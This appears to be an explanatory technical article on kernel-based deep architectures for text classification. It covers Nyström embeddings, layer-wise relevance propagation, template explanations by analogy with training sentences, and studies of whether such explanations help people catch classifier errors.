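The high score makes it hard for the rest of the network to sort the two questions by answer type. Two feature vectors of length 1 with a dot product of 0.98 are √(2 − 2 × 0.98) = 0.2 apart, so their similarities to any one landmark can differ by at most 0.2. The network has to separate the questions using small differences spread over many landmarks, and an auditor comparing the two lists of similarities might not see why the labels differ.

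The similarities also need explaining. They depend on a parser, which can analyze a sentence incorrectly, and on word vectors whose individual numbers have no stated meaning. An auditor can trace a decision to a landmark without learning why the landmark received a high similarity score.

### Turning similarities into coordinates

Raw similarities are awkward coordinates for a network because landmarks overlap. If two landmarks are nearly identical, their similarities record the same resemblance twice. The Nyström method, which Williams and Seeger applied to kernel machines in 2001, corrects for this overlap and also approximates the full table of kernel values.

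Let φ(x) be the implicit feature vector of an input x, and let z₁, …, zₗ be the landmarks. The row vector c contains the similarities of x to the landmarks, and the table W contains the similarities among the landmarks themselves. The aim is to find weights a₁, …, aₗ that bring a combination of landmarks as close as possible to the input. The squared distance is

‖φ(x) − Σ aⱼφ(zⱼ)‖² = k(x, x) − 2acᵀ + aWaᵀ

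and it is smallest when a = cW⁻¹. Two inputs x and y, each replaced by its best combination of landmarks, then have the dot product

c_x W⁻¹ c_yᵀ

This is the Nyström approximation to k(x, y). If some landmarks are redundant, W has no inverse and a pseudo-inverse takes its place. Stacking the similarities of all n training inputs to the landmarks into a table C gives an approximation to the whole Gram matrix, K ≈ CW⁻¹Cᵀ, which requires only n × l kernel values instead of n × n.

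To obtain coordinates, one splits W⁻¹ into two equal halves. Because W is symmetric, it factors as W = USUᵀ, where the columns of U are perpendicular vectors of length 1 and S has positive numbers on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Therefore

W⁻¹ = US^(−1/2) S^(−1/2) Uᵀ

and the approximate kernel value is the ordinary dot product of c_x US^(−1/2) and c_y US^(−1/2). The coordinates of an input, its Nyström embedding, are

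x̃ = c U S^(−1/2)

As an example, suppose two landmarks have a similarity of 0.5 to each other, and an input has similarities c = (0.8, 0.6) to them. Every text has a similarity of 1 with itself.

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Diagonal of S | 1.5 and 0.5 |
| Columns of U | (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2 |
| cU | (0.990, 0.141) |
| Divide by √1.5 and √0.5 | x̃ = (0.808, 0.200) |
| Squared length of x̃ | 0.693 |

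The squared length should equal the input's similarity to itself, which is 1. The embedding loses 31% of it because no combination of the two landmarks can reproduce that part of the input. It would lose nothing if the input were identical to one of the landmarks.

This loss limits which texts the network can distinguish. Another text with the same similarities to the landmarks, 0.8 and 0.6, would receive the same embedding and therefore the same output. The true similarity between the two texts could be anywhere from 0.39 to 1, depending on how far the parts missing from their embeddings agree. Adding landmarks reduces the loss but requires more kernel calculations for every new text.

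Croce and colleagues pick the landmarks at random from the training data. *Explaining non-linear Classifier Decisions within Kernel-based Deep Architectures* (Croce, Rossini and Basili, 2018) mentions that more complex selection rules made no statistically significant difference, but does not include the results. Random selection is convenient, but it may leave a rare type of question without a similar landmark. The embedding then loses more information about that question, and its explanation has to rely on poor analogies.

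### The network layer by layer

*Deep Learning in Semantic Kernel Spaces* (Croce, Filice and colleagues, 2017) introduced the KDA. Its input layer holds the list c, which has one kernel value per landmark. The Nyström layer multiplies this list by the matrix US^(−1/2) to produce x̃. Training leaves the matrix unchanged, and allowing it to change made no significant difference in preliminary experiments.

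One or more hidden layers follow. Each multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a constant to every entry and replaces negative results with zero:

xₜ = max(0, xₜ₋₁Hₜ + bₜ)

Each hidden layer has as many units as there are landmarks. A final layer computes one score per category, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. Training adjusts the hidden and final layers to predict the correct labels, with a penalty on large weights. With 500 landmarks, six categories and one hidden layer, the network has about 254,000 trainable parameters, less than 0.3% of the number in BERT-base.

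Without its hidden layers, the KDA would be a kernel machine with the landmarks as its stored examples, because each category's score would be c multiplied by a fixed set of weights, plus a constant. An auditor could then read off each landmark's exact contribution, as in the table for the Zimbabwe question.

In a network with hidden layers, each hidden unit either passes its value on or outputs zero. For a given text, the active units form a weighted sum of landmark similarities, but another text may activate different units, which changes the weights. The California question could count heavily towards Location for one text and hardly at all for another that is just as similar to the question. Croce and colleagues therefore use LRP to estimate each landmark's contribution to a particular decision.

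### Accuracy and the number of landmarks

Croce and colleagues trained the 2017 version, with two hidden layers, on 5,452 questions in six categories and tested it on another 500. They averaged the results over five random choices of landmarks. For comparison, they used a different method to train a linear classifier on the same Nyström embeddings. This classifier amounts to a KDA without hidden layers.

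| Landmarks | KDA accuracy | Linear classifier accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 88.5% | 84.1% |
| 200 | 92.2% | 88.7% |
| 400 | 93.7% | 91.6% |
| 600 | 94.3% | 92.8% |
| 800 | 94.3% | 93.0% |
| 1,000 | 94.2% | 93.6% |

A support vector machine, a type of kernel machine, reached 95.0% with the same kernel and no approximation, but it had to compare every new question with 3,873 training questions, about 71% of the training set. The KDA needed 97% fewer comparisons with 100 landmarks and 74% fewer with 1,000. A convolutional network, a common kind of text classifier at the time, reached 93.6%.

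The KDA gets most of its improvement from the first 400 landmarks. Later differences are too small to mean much, since one test question is worth 0.2 percentage points. The gap between the KDA and the linear classifier shrinks from 4.4 points at 100 landmarks to 0.6 points, or three questions, at 1,000. For this task, a developer could remove the hidden layers while losing little accuracy and get contributions that add up exactly, but each explanation would then have up to 1,000 terms.

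In their 2019 study of explanations, Croce and colleagues used a KDA with 500 landmarks and one hidden layer, and it labelled 93.6% of the test questions correctly. They reported 92.6% on the same questions in 2018, with what appears to be the same set-up. The difference is only five questions, and a new random draw of landmarks or different training settings could easily produce it.

Hidden layers helped more on other tasks, such as ranking the comments on an internet forum by how well they answered a question. The KDA, with 800 landmarks, had an F1 score of 0.680, compared with 0.653 for the linear classifier and 0.644 for the full support vector machine, which stored 11,322 examples. (F1 combines the share of selected items that are right with the share of right items that the model selects.) A more flexible model built on an approximation to the kernel can therefore beat a model that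 uses the full kernel.

Another task was to find the parts of a sentence that fill a role in the action it describes. The KDA's F1 score was 0.760 with 400 landmarks, compared with 0.702 for the full support vector machine. The KDA had an advantage in this comparison because it trained on 100,000 examples and the support vector machine on 10,000. However, the linear classifier also trained on 100,000 examples and scored 0.704, so the hidden layers are a more plausible source of the improvement than the extra data alone.

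The 2019 study also covered argument classification, which assigns roles to parts of a sentence that have already been marked. In the command "Bring the fruit onto the dining table", "the fruit" is the Theme, the thing moved, and "onto the dining table" is the Goal. The data consisted of 1,300 examples from about 650 spoken commands to a household robot. With 200 landmarks, the KDA was 96.1% accurate when repeatedly trained on nine tenths of the data and tested on the rest.

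Similarity in this task depended on more than grammar. According to the 2018 study, half of the kernel came from a tree kernel and half from comparing the commands' frames, which are the types of action they describe, such as Bringing or Placing. Two phrases can therefore be similar partly because someone has already labelled both commands as Bringing. An auditor shown only the two sentences would not see this.

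Rossini and colleagues repeated the experiment in Italian with about 240 commands and 100 landmarks. Accuracy was 91.2%, but the test set had only about 90 examples, so the 95% margin of error is roughly 6 points. Grammatical trees were also not available, so they used simpler trees built from the frames. For both reasons, the lower accuracy is weak evidence that the method works less well in Italian.

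### A separate network or a copy of one

In all these experiments, the KDA learned from human-assigned labels. Suppose a company uses a BERT classifier to sort questions and trains a KDA on the same data. Both label the Zimbabwe question as Location, and the KDA's decision traces back to the California question. This is evidence only about the KDA, because BERT, a transformer (the type of network behind current language models), may have relied on something else.

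To turn the KDA into a surrogate, a developer could train it on the transformer's predicted probabilities instead of the correct labels. The developer would then need to measure its fidelity on new texts, as with any other surrogate.

The fixed kernel would make some of the transformer's behaviour hard to copy. Suppose the transformer gives Location a probability of 0.97 for the question about Ethiopia and 0.02 for the one about Nigeria. The Nyström embeddings of the two questions are at most 0.2 apart, so the KDA's output would have to change almost completely over a short distance. Hidden layers can represent such a steep change, but the penalty on large weights discourages it. Adding landmarks would not recover information that the kernel leaves out. For example, a parse tree does not record a text's layout, so a KDA could not reproduce a transformer's reaction to layout.

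Using a KDA in place of the transformer avoids the copying problem, but the developer may lose some accuracy. The 2017 experiments do not show how much, because they predate BERT and compare the KDA with support vector machines and convolutional networks. Rossini and colleagues recommend the method for short texts and for classifying segments of longer ones, where a whole sentence is a natural unit of comparison.

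Applying LRP directly to a transformer would not produce the same kind of explanation. The backward calculation ends at the network's inputs, which are landmarks in a KDA but would be the words of the classified text in a transformer. Croce and colleagues leave the use of LRP on more complex networks to future work. The landmark layer can in principle use any suitable kernel, including one computed from a trained transformer instead of a parse tree.

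## Explaining a decision by analogy with training sentences

A KDA with hidden layers has no fixed weight for each landmark, so explaining a decision starts with working out how much each landmark contributed to it. Croce and colleagues do this with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a method Bach and colleagues introduced in 2015 to show which pixels of an image led a network to its answer. They then keep a few landmarks with large contributions, discard those whose labels do not fit the decision, and insert one or more of the rest into a sentence template. Each step makes the explanation easier to read but removes some information about what the network did.

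### Passing the score back to the landmarks

LRP starts with the network's score for a class and divides it among the units in the layer below. Each unit then divides its share among the units below it, until the whole calculation reaches the input. The amount that arrives at an input is that input's relevance. Croce and colleagues use the ε-rule, under which unit j passes to unit i the amount

R(i←j) = Rⱼ × zᵢⱼ / (zⱼ + ε·sign(zⱼ))

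Here Rⱼ is the relevance of unit j, and zᵢⱼ is unit i's contribution to unit j, which equals the value of i times the weight on their connection. The total zⱼ includes the constant that the layer adds, and the small positive number ε prevents division by zero. A unit's relevance is the sum of the amounts it receives from other units. The calculation takes about as much computation as running the network once.

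In the earlier example, the input has similarities of 0.8 and 0.6 to two landmarks, which have a similarity of 0.5 to each other, and its Nyström embedding is (0.808, 0.200). Suppose the class score is the first coordinate minus the second, or 0.608. With a negligible ε, the coordinates receive relevances of 0.808 and −0.200, which they divide between the landmarks as follows:

| | Landmark 1 | Landmark 2 | Total |
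|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the input | 0.8 | 0.6 | |
| Relevance from the first coordinate | 0.462 | 0.346 | 0.808 |
| Relevance from the second coordinate | −0.800 | 0.600 | −0.200 |
| Total relevance | −0.338 | 0.946 | 0.608 |

The class score subtracts the second coordinate, which is the similarity to landmark 1 minus the similarity to landmark 2. The input is more similar to landmark 1, so this coordinate lowers its class score.

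When ε is negligible, the ε-rule for a KDA makes a landmark's relevance equal to its similarity to the text multiplied by a slope. The slope is the rate at which the class score would change if only that similarity changed. In the example, the slopes are −0.423 and 1.577. Similarity does not depend on the task, but relevance does, as Croce and colleagues note, because training determines the slopes.

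### How overlapping landmarks trade credit

If two landmarks were exact duplicates, every text would be equally similar to both. Raising one slope by 10 and lowering the other by 10 would leave every score unchanged but move a large amount of relevance from one landmark to the other. The network's outputs alone cannot show which division is right. The Nyström layer treats exact duplicates alike, but near-duplicates can receive large relevances with opposite signs. If the two landmarks in the example had a similarity of 0.9 instead of 0.5, the score would fall to 0.271 while the relevances grew to −1.378 and 1.649. An explanation that cited only landmark 2 would then be based on a contribution six times as large as the score.

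*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) notes that in a purely linear network, an input's relevance under the ε-rule equals its leave-one-out score, the fall in the output when only that input is set to zero. Setting the input for landmark 1 to zero would require a text with the same similarity to landmark 2 but none to landmark 1. When the landmarks have a similarity of 0.9, any text with a similarity of 0.6 to landmark 2 has a similarity of at least 0.19 to landmark 1, so the relevance describes a change that no text could produce.

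An auditor should therefore be cautious about comparing the relevances of similar landmarks. The total relevance of a group of near-duplicates, such as all the landmarks that begin with "How many", would be more stable because the opposite amounts largely cancel in the sum.

### Analogies that similarity alone might not select

Croce and colleagues list pairs of similar questions from their question-classification experiment together with a landmark that LRP selected for each. Three of the pairs are:

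| Questions | Similarity of the questions | Selected landmarks | Similarity of the landmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| "What was FDR's dog's name?" (Entity) and "What was J.F.K.'s wife's name?" (Human) | 0.97 | "What is the name of David Letterman's dog?" and "What was Darth Vader's son named?" | 0.49 |
| "What is the Ohio state bird?" and "What is the pH scale?" (both Entity) | 0.90 | "What is the name of David Letterman's dog?" and "What is viscosity?" | 0.61 |
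| "What was the last year that the Chicago Cubs won the World Series?" and "What is the average speed of the horses at the Kentucky Derby?" (both Number) | 0.73 | "The film Jaws was made in what year?" and "What is average salary of restaurant manager in United States?" | 0.31 |

The questions about the dog and the wife are so similar that ranking landmarks by similarity would tend to put the same ones near the top for both, but LRP selected a question about a pet for the dog question and one about a family member for the wife question.

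This pair is weaker evidence for LRP than it looks. The explanations only draw analogies with landmarks that have the predicted label, so two questions with different labels must receive different landmarks. Picking the most similar landmark with the predicted label might have produced the same analogies. The pairs with matching labels are more convincing, since both questions could have received the same landmark. But the list does not include the landmarks that similarity alone would have selected, and "average speed" and "average salary" are an easy match for a kernel that compares words and grammar.

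### From relevance to a sentence

Croce and colleagues keep at most k = 5 landmarks with the highest positive relevance and five with the lowest negative relevance. Slightly changing k made no particular difference to their explanations.

They then check whether each landmark's label is consistent with the explanation. If the explanation supports a class, such as Location, the rule is:

| Landmark's label | Positive relevance | Negative relevance |
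|---|---|---|
| Location | Keep | Discard |
| Any other class | Discard | Keep |

An explanation can also argue that a text does not belong to a class, in which case the "Keep" and "Discard" entries change places.

A template turns the remaining landmarks into a sentence. The examples below all explain why a KDA labelled "this plate" as the Theme, the thing moved, in the command "Robot put this plate in the center of the table":

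- **Single:** "This plate" is the Theme because it recalls "the soap" in "Can you put the soap in the washing machine?" This template uses only the landmark with the highest positive relevance.
- **Conjunctive:** The sentence also mentions "my coat" in "Hang my coat in the closet in the bedroom". It can include up to k landmarks with positive relevance.
- **Contrastive:** "This plate" recalls "the soap", and it is not the Goal because it does not recall "on the counter" in "Put the plate on the counter". The second landmark is the one with the lowest negative relevance among those that passed the label check.

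If no landmark passes the check, the system states the class without giving a reason.

### What each step leaves out

The ε-rule divides up the input's contributions but not the constants in the network. Suppose a hidden unit adds similarities of 0.8 and 0.6 and subtracts a constant of 1, giving 0.4. If this is the class score, the landmarks receive relevances of 0.8 and 0.6, which sum to 1.4, and the constant accounts for the remaining −1. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, note that relevances add up exactly to the score only if all such constants are zero. Relevance can also differ from the effect of removing a landmark's similarity. Without the 0.6, the sum would be −0.2 and the unit would output zero, so the score would fall by 0.4 instead of 0.6.

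Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024) explain in *AttnLRP* that leaving the constants out of the calculation can make matters worse. Take a unit with contributions of 0.3 and −0.5 and a constant of 0.6, which again gives 0.4. Dividing the 0.4 in proportion to the two contributions alone assigns them −0.6 and 1.0, so evidence for the class appears as evidence against it and vice versa. Dividing the constant equally among the inputs avoids this problem, but it can assign relevance to an input whose value is zero. The next step then divides by a number close to zero, which makes the relevances extremely large.

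The result also depends on where the calculation starts. Croce and colleagues give the probability of a class as an example of a starting value. When a network gives one class a probability near 1, its probabilities barely respond to small changes in the scores fed into the softmax function, so very little relevance passes back. Achtibat and colleagues avoid this by starting from the score before the softmax function.

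The cut-off limits the number of landmarks regardless of their share of the total relevance. In a KDA with 500 landmarks, it removes at least 490, and readers cannot tell from the finished sentence whether those 490 mattered. Because the label check comes after the cut-off, a landmark in sixth place cannot replace one that the check discards.

The label check can remove the largest contributions altogether. The two-landmark example shows how the explanation of a Location decision changes with the landmarks' labels, although the network's calculation stays the same:

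| Label of landmark 1 (relevance −0.338) | Label of landmark 2 (relevance 0.946) | Landmarks available to the templates |
|---|---|---|
| Number | Location | Both |
| Location | Location | Landmark 2 |
| Location | Number | None |

In the second row, the reader would see an analogy with one Location question and no sign that a more similar Location question counted against the decision. The check is sensible, because an explanation like "this is a Location since it recalls a Number question" would baffle most readers. Some of the discarded relevance may also come from overlap between landmarks rather than evidence for another class. But an auditor looking for mistakes needs to know about conflicting evidence, and stating how much relevance the check removed would warn them without complicating the analogy.

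The contrastive template has a different problem when the score belongs to the predicted class. A landmark has negative relevance because the text resembles it and that resemblance lowers the score. A landmark with no similarity to the text would have zero relevance. For the first row of the table, the template would produce the claim that the text does not recall landmark 1, even though landmark 1 is the more similar of the two. It would be accurate to say that the text resembles landmark 1 and that this resemblance lowers the score for Location.

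Some contrasts are accurate but uninformative. For example, the system explained that "What is angiotensin?" is not a Number question because it differs from "What was Einstein's IQ?" Croce and colleagues call this explanation correct but obvious and suggest that a contrast with a likelier class, such as Entity or Description, would have been more useful.

The wording also leaves the reason for the analogy unclear. An early version of the templates called the text "similar to" the landmark, which a reader could check against the kernel value. The 2019 version replaced this with "recalls me of", which fits relevance better but makes no definite claim. For example, the explanation for labelling "How many Admirals are there in the U.S. Navy?" as Number was that it recalled "How many words are there in the Spanish language?" Croce and colleagues take "How many" to be the decisive phrase. But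 the questions also share "are there in the", and LRP traces relevance only as far as the landmark, so it cannot show which part of the resemblance mattered. Listing the grammatical fragments that contributed most to the kernel value could help, although this would explain the similarity and not how the network used it.

A reader may think of a plausible connection between a sentence and the training example offered as an explanation, even when the network is wrong. The KDA labelled "What is the sales tax in Minnesota?" as Number by analogy with "What is the population of Mozambique?", but the correct label was Entity. In one 2018 paper, Croce and colleagues described this explanation as perfectly fine because it expressed the reason for the decision. In another paper from the same year, they called it misleading because the decision was wrong. Both descriptions can be true, since a faithful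 explanation of a wrong decision may still persuade someone to accept it.

### Criticism of LRP and its use on transformers

A KDA combines its inputs only by adding them and replacing negative results with zero. Transformers also multiply together quantities that each depend on the text. Their attention layers calculate how much weight each word should give to every other word, then multiply those weights by values computed from the words. Dividing credit for a product is harder than for a sum, because every factor is necessary for the whole result.

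You et al. illustrate the problem with 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. A common LRP rule divides the relevance of a product equally between its two factors. If a network computes (2 × 3) × 4, the inputs 2, 3 and 4 receive 6, 6 and 12. If it computes 2 × (3 × 4), they receive 12, 6 and 6. The two networks always give the same output, but their LRP explanations differ. Critics call this a failure of implementation invariance, the principle that networks computing the same function should receive the same explanation.

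This objection does not affect the ε-rule on a KDA when ε is negligible and the constants keep their share. Relevance is then similarity times slope, and a function has the same slope however it is computed. On a large transformer, however, multiplying inputs by slopes works badly. Achtibat and colleagues tested it on film reviews with LLaMa 2-7b, a language model with 7 billion parameters. They compared the results of removing the least relevant words first with those of removing the most relevant words first, where a larger gap is better. Multiplying inputs by slopes scored 0.12, barely above the −0.01 for random relevances.

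Developers have therefore designed special rules for transformers. In 2022, Ali and colleagues proposed treating the attention weights as constants, so that all the relevance passes through the values they multiply. Achtibat and colleagues object that this ignores how the network computed the weights. Their method, AttnLRP, divides relevance equally between the weights and the values, then uses a linear approximation to pass the weights' share back through the softmax function that produced them. AttnLRP scored 2.50 on the same reviews, compared with 1.72 when the weights were treated as constants. Earlier rules that forced all the relevance through the softmax produced numbers as large as 10¹⁵ in one example.

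You et al. obtained a different ranking with BERT-base when they compared relevance with leave-one-out scores. On short film reviews, the correlation was 0.52 for LRP with constant attention weights and 0.22 for AttnLRP. On longer reviews, the correlations were almost equal, at 0.26 and 0.25. But leave-one-out is a questionable standard for long texts because, like comprehensiveness, it understates the importance of a word that has a substitute. When words were removed from the longer reviews in order of relevance, both versions of LRP did much better than leave-one-out.

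Arras and colleagues used grammar to decide which words should matter. They explained why a model preferred a singular or plural verb, then checked whether the verb's subject was among the two most relevant tokens (words or pieces of words). The table gives the share of sentences in which it was. ALTI-Logit, another method that divides a score among tokens, also treats attention weights as constants.

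| Model | LRP with constant attention weights | AttnLRP | ALTI-Logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 0.69 | 0.78 | Not tested |
| GPT2-small | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.87 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.69 |

No method was best on every model, and Arras and colleagues could not explain why. The test also assumes that a model used the subject whenever it chose the right verb, but the model could have relied on another word that happened to agree with the verb.

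More recent work has extended LRP without settling which rules are right. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) argues that existing rules are unfaithful because they ignore how a transformer represents the positions of words, and it adds rules that account for these positions. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) introduces software that applies LRP to individual mathematical operations, so developers do not have to write new code for each type of network. The software covered all but one of 31,465 operations in 15 models. This makes LRP easier to apply, but its rules can still divide relevance badly.

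*Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026) tests combinations of rules on three transformer architectures that analyse gene activity. For each architecture, it selects the combination that performs best when the most relevant genes are masked. The masking test uses different cells from those that supplied the relevances. An auditor could choose rules for a text classifier in the same way, but would need texts not used in that choice to measure how faithful the chosen combination was.

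## Testing whether the explanations help people catch errors

An explanation by analogy should lead a person to accept a network's correct decisions and reject its wrong ones. Croce and colleagues tested this for the KDA in 2018 and 2019. Both times, annotators saw a text, the KDA's label and an explanation, and rated how convincing the explanation was without knowing whether the label was correct.

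### Information gain

The 2018 test treats an explanation as information about whether a decision is correct. A person estimates the probability that the decision is correct before reading the explanation (the prior) and again afterwards (the posterior). A useful explanation raises this probability when the decision is correct and lowers it when the decision is wrong. A misleading explanation does the opposite, and a useless one leaves the probability unchanged.

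The annotators did not state probabilities themselves. They chose one of five ratings, and Croce and colleagues assigned a posterior to each. The gain, in bits, comes from a measure that Kononenko and Bratko published in 1991. If a rating moves belief towards the true verdict ("correct" or "wrong"), the gain is log₂(posterior/prior) for that verdict. If it moves belief towards the false verdict, the same formula for the false verdict gives the loss. With a prior of 0.5, the ratings are worth:

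| Rating | Assigned probability that the decision is correct | Gain if it is correct | Gain if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very Good | 0.95 | 0.93 | −0.93 |
| Good | 0.80 | 0.68 | −0.68 |
| Weak | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Bad | 0.20 | −0.68 | 0.68 |
| Incoherent | 0.05 | −0.93 | 0.93 |

The final score is the average gain divided by the sample's entropy, which is the information needed to determine whether a decision is correct. When half of the decisions are wrong, the entropy is 1 bit.

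Three annotators rated 300 explanations of question labels, 100 for each of the three templates. Two annotators rated 692 explanations from the robot-command task. Rossini and colleagues later had one annotator rate 192 explanations for the Italian commands.

| Template | Questions | English commands | Italian commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single | 0.548 | 0.669 | 0.561 |
| Conjunctive | 0.514 | 0.662 | 0.632 |
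| Contrastive | 0.576 | 0.667 | 0.651 |

Croce and colleagues conclude that the explanations supplied more than half of the required information for questions and about two thirds for commands. These figures are hard to interpret because they combine how often the annotators were right with how strong their ratings were. A score of 0.548 could come from annotators who used only Good and Bad and were right 90% of the time, or who used only Very Good and Incoherent and were right 80% of the time.

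Only a quarter of the Italian decisions were wrong, so the prior was 0.75, and a Good rating for a correct decision was worth 0.09 bits instead of 0.68. Rossini and colleagues suggest that this imbalance may explain the slightly lower Italian results.

### Audit Accuracy

In 2019, Croce and colleagues replaced the assigned probabilities with a simple verdict. Very Good and Good count as accepting the decision. Uncertain (the new name for Weak), Bad and Incoherent count as rejecting it. Audit Accuracy is the share of verdicts that are right:

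Audit Accuracy = (correct decisions accepted + wrong decisions rejected) / all explanations judged

Each annotator again saw equal numbers of correct and wrong decisions. An annotator who accepts 46 of 50 correct decisions and rejects 43 of 50 wrong ones scores 89%. An annotator who accepts everything scores 50%, so explanations that are merely persuasive do not lead to high scores.

For question classification, three annotators each judged 300 explanations, 100 per template, with an agreement of 0.82. None was a native English speaker. One had no technical background, one was a graduate student in language processing, and one was an expert in the field. For the robot commands, two annotators with at least graduate-level knowledge of the field judged about 700 explanations, with an agreement of 0.89.

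| Task and template | Audit Accuracy | Correlation of acceptance with correctness | Correlation of rating with correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, single | 89.3% | 0.789 | 0.761 |
| Questions, conjunctive | 84.7% | 0.694 | 0.712 |
| Questions, contrastive | 86.3% | 0.728 | 0.772 |
| Commands, single | 91.6% | 0.833 | 0.801 |
| Commands, conjunctive | 93.4% | 0.869 | 0.819 |
| Commands, contrastive | 88.4% | 0.773 | 0.787 |

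The correlation between acceptance and correctness adds little to the Audit Accuracy. In a balanced sample, it is close to twice the Audit Accuracy minus 1, which is 0.786 for the first row. The reported correlation is slightly higher, which suggests that the annotators were somewhat better at either accepting correct decisions or rejecting wrong ones. For the single template on questions, the success rates on these two tasks work out at about 93% and 85%, but the correlation does not show which is which.

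Croce and colleagues suggest that the extra analogies in the longer templates did not always add meaningful information. But the conjunctive template ranked last on questions and first on commands, and in 2018 the contrastive template had the highest information gain on questions. With 100 explanations per template, the 95% margin of error is about 6 points, which is too large to rank the templates on questions.

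There is even less evidence on wrong decisions. A KDA that labels 93.6% of 500 test questions correctly makes 32 mistakes, but the audit needed about 50 explanations of wrong decisions per template. Unless Croce and colleagues used other data, some mistakes must have appeared more than once, perhaps as an argument for the wrong class and again as an argument against the right one. If the catch rate is based on 32 questions, its margin of error is more than 10 percentage points.

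### What a rejection is worth in ordinary use

Croce and colleagues write that users' judgments may even improve the application's overall accuracy. Whether they would depends on how often the network is wrong, which in ordinary use is much less than half the time.

Suppose the network labels 10,000 questions with 93.6% accuracy, and an auditor accepts 90% of the correct labels and rejects 90% of the wrong ones:

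| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct label | 8,424 | 936 | 9,360 |
| Wrong label | 64 | 576 | 640 |
| Total | 8,488 | 1,512 | 10,000 |

Only 576 of the 1,512 rejected labels (38%) are real errors. The auditor's verdicts are right 90% of the time, but accepting every label without reading anything would be right 93.6% of the time. If the auditor were right about 93% of the correct labels and 85% of the wrong ones, about 45% of the rejected labels would be real errors. With those rates swapped, the share would be about 30%. Accepting every label would also do better on the robot commands, where the KDA's accuracy was 96.1% and the best template's Audit Accuracy was 93.4%.

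The audit can still be useful as a filter. Fewer than 1% of the accepted labels are wrong, and if a second person relabels the 1,512 rejected questions correctly, overall accuracy rises to 99.4%. This review is needed because a rejection does not show which of the six labels is correct. To improve on the network, the second person must exceed its 62% accuracy on the rejected questions. The claim of improved accuracy therefore holds for an audit followed by a competent review of about 15% of the questions.

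The 90% hit rate may also not hold in an audit. The annotators in 2018 knew the overall balance of correct and wrong decisions, so they had good reason to be suspicious. An auditor who sees one error in every 16 questions could get used to accepting answers and miss more errors.

### What the annotators may have been judging

Most people can tell without an analogy that "What is the capital of Zimbabwe?" asks for a location. They can also see that Description is an odd label for "Mexican pesos are worth what in U.S. dollars?" The KDA gave that label in 2018 by analogy with "What is the Bernoulli Principle?", and all three annotators rated the explanation Incoherent. The annotators may have been reacting to the analogy, the label or both. Croce and colleagues told the 2019 annotators to judge only how much they trusted the explanation, but people find it hard to ignore an answer they already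 know.

Information gain does not remove this problem, although its definition suggests that it should. Rossini and colleagues define the prior as the user's belief without the explanation, but they calculate it as the share of correct decisions in the sample. An annotator who was already 95% sure that the label for the question about pesos was wrong learned nothing from the analogy, yet the Incoherent rating still counts as a gain of 0.93 bits from the explanation.

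Balancing the sample does not help either, because the annotators in the KDA audit judged whether the label was correct, and anyone who knows the right answer scores 100% even if they ignore the explanation. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes an experiment in which balancing does work, because participants had to predict an image classifier's output. The classifier was wrong on half of the images, so anyone who simply named what was in the picture would score 50%, and a higher score required some understanding of the model.

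Croce and colleagues report no control groups, in which annotators would see the same questions and labels with a different explanation or none. Three such groups would help to explain the 89.3%:

| Shown with the question and label | What a score near 89% would mean |
|---|---|
| Nothing | The annotators can judge the labels unaided |
| The most similar landmark with the predicted label | The kernel finds analogies that are just as helpful without LRP |
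| A random landmark with the predicted label | Any example of the class is enough |

The last possibility deserves more attention for the robot commands, because few people know what a CoTheme is and an example would make the label easier to check. That would help people, but almost any clear example could do the same, whether or not the network used it.

The scoring rule also makes the results harder to interpret, because annotators were told to choose Uncertain whenever the KDA gave no reason for its label, and Uncertain counts as a rejection. If missing reasons are more common for wrong decisions, some of the rejections counted as successes are cases where annotators had no analogy to judge.

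Later experiments have included the missing comparison. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) describes a study that randomly assigned each participant to one of five conditions, one of which showed an AI system's answers to science and mathematics problems without any explanation. Researchers can also use material that participants cannot judge unaided, as *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions* (2025) does with an unfamiliar script.

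### Controlled studies with similar training examples

Lai and Tan (2018), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, asked people to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones, a suitable task because people are bad at it. The classifier was a linear support vector machine that used word counts and was 87% accurate. In each condition, 80 participants judged 20 reviews each. The example-based explanation was the most similar genuine review and the most similar fake review from the training data.

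| What participants saw with the review | Their accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 51.1% |
| The classifier's label | 61.9% |
| The label and two similar reviews | 69.7% |
| The label and the classifier's most important words highlighted | 72.5% |
| The label and a statement that the classifier is 87% accurate | 74.6% |

Showing similar reviews without the classifier's label made no significant difference to accuracy. Showing them with the label raised accuracy by 7.8 points, but the whole gain could come from people trusting a usually correct classifier more, rather than getting better at spotting its errors. Someone who followed the classifier on a random 66% of reviews would be right about 62% of the time, and following it on a random 77% would raise that to about 70%. Lai and Tan found that participants followed correct labels more often than wrong ones, but the difference was not statistically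 significant in the condition with similar reviews.

A reanalysis by Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, makes this account more likely. They estimated that the similar reviews raised accuracy by 8 points (95% confidence interval 4 to 11) and that highlighting random words raised it by 7 points (3 to 10). Random highlighting carries no information about the classifier's reasoning, so an explanation in this task has to raise accuracy by more than 7 points before one can credit its content.

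Guo and colleagues also reanalysed a study in which people judged whether reviews of books and beers were positive. None of the explanations consisted of training examples, and their effects ranged from −2 to +1 points. They argue that this was predictable because the explanations added almost no relevant information to what people had already used. They recommend first measuring how well people decide without explanations, to see how much they could improve. Sorting simple questions by the type of answer is probably more like judging whether a beer review is positive than detecting whether a review is fake.

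*Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2023) reports more encouraging results. Half of the 26 participants guessed people's professions from online biographies, and the other half guessed incomes from census data. The biography classifier was a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees. Each participant judged 16 cases alone, then again with the classifier's prediction and an explanation. Half of the cases came with LIME's word highlights and half with the two most similar training examples, each with its true label and the classifier's prediction. The researchers chose cases so that the classifier was wrong on six of the 16.

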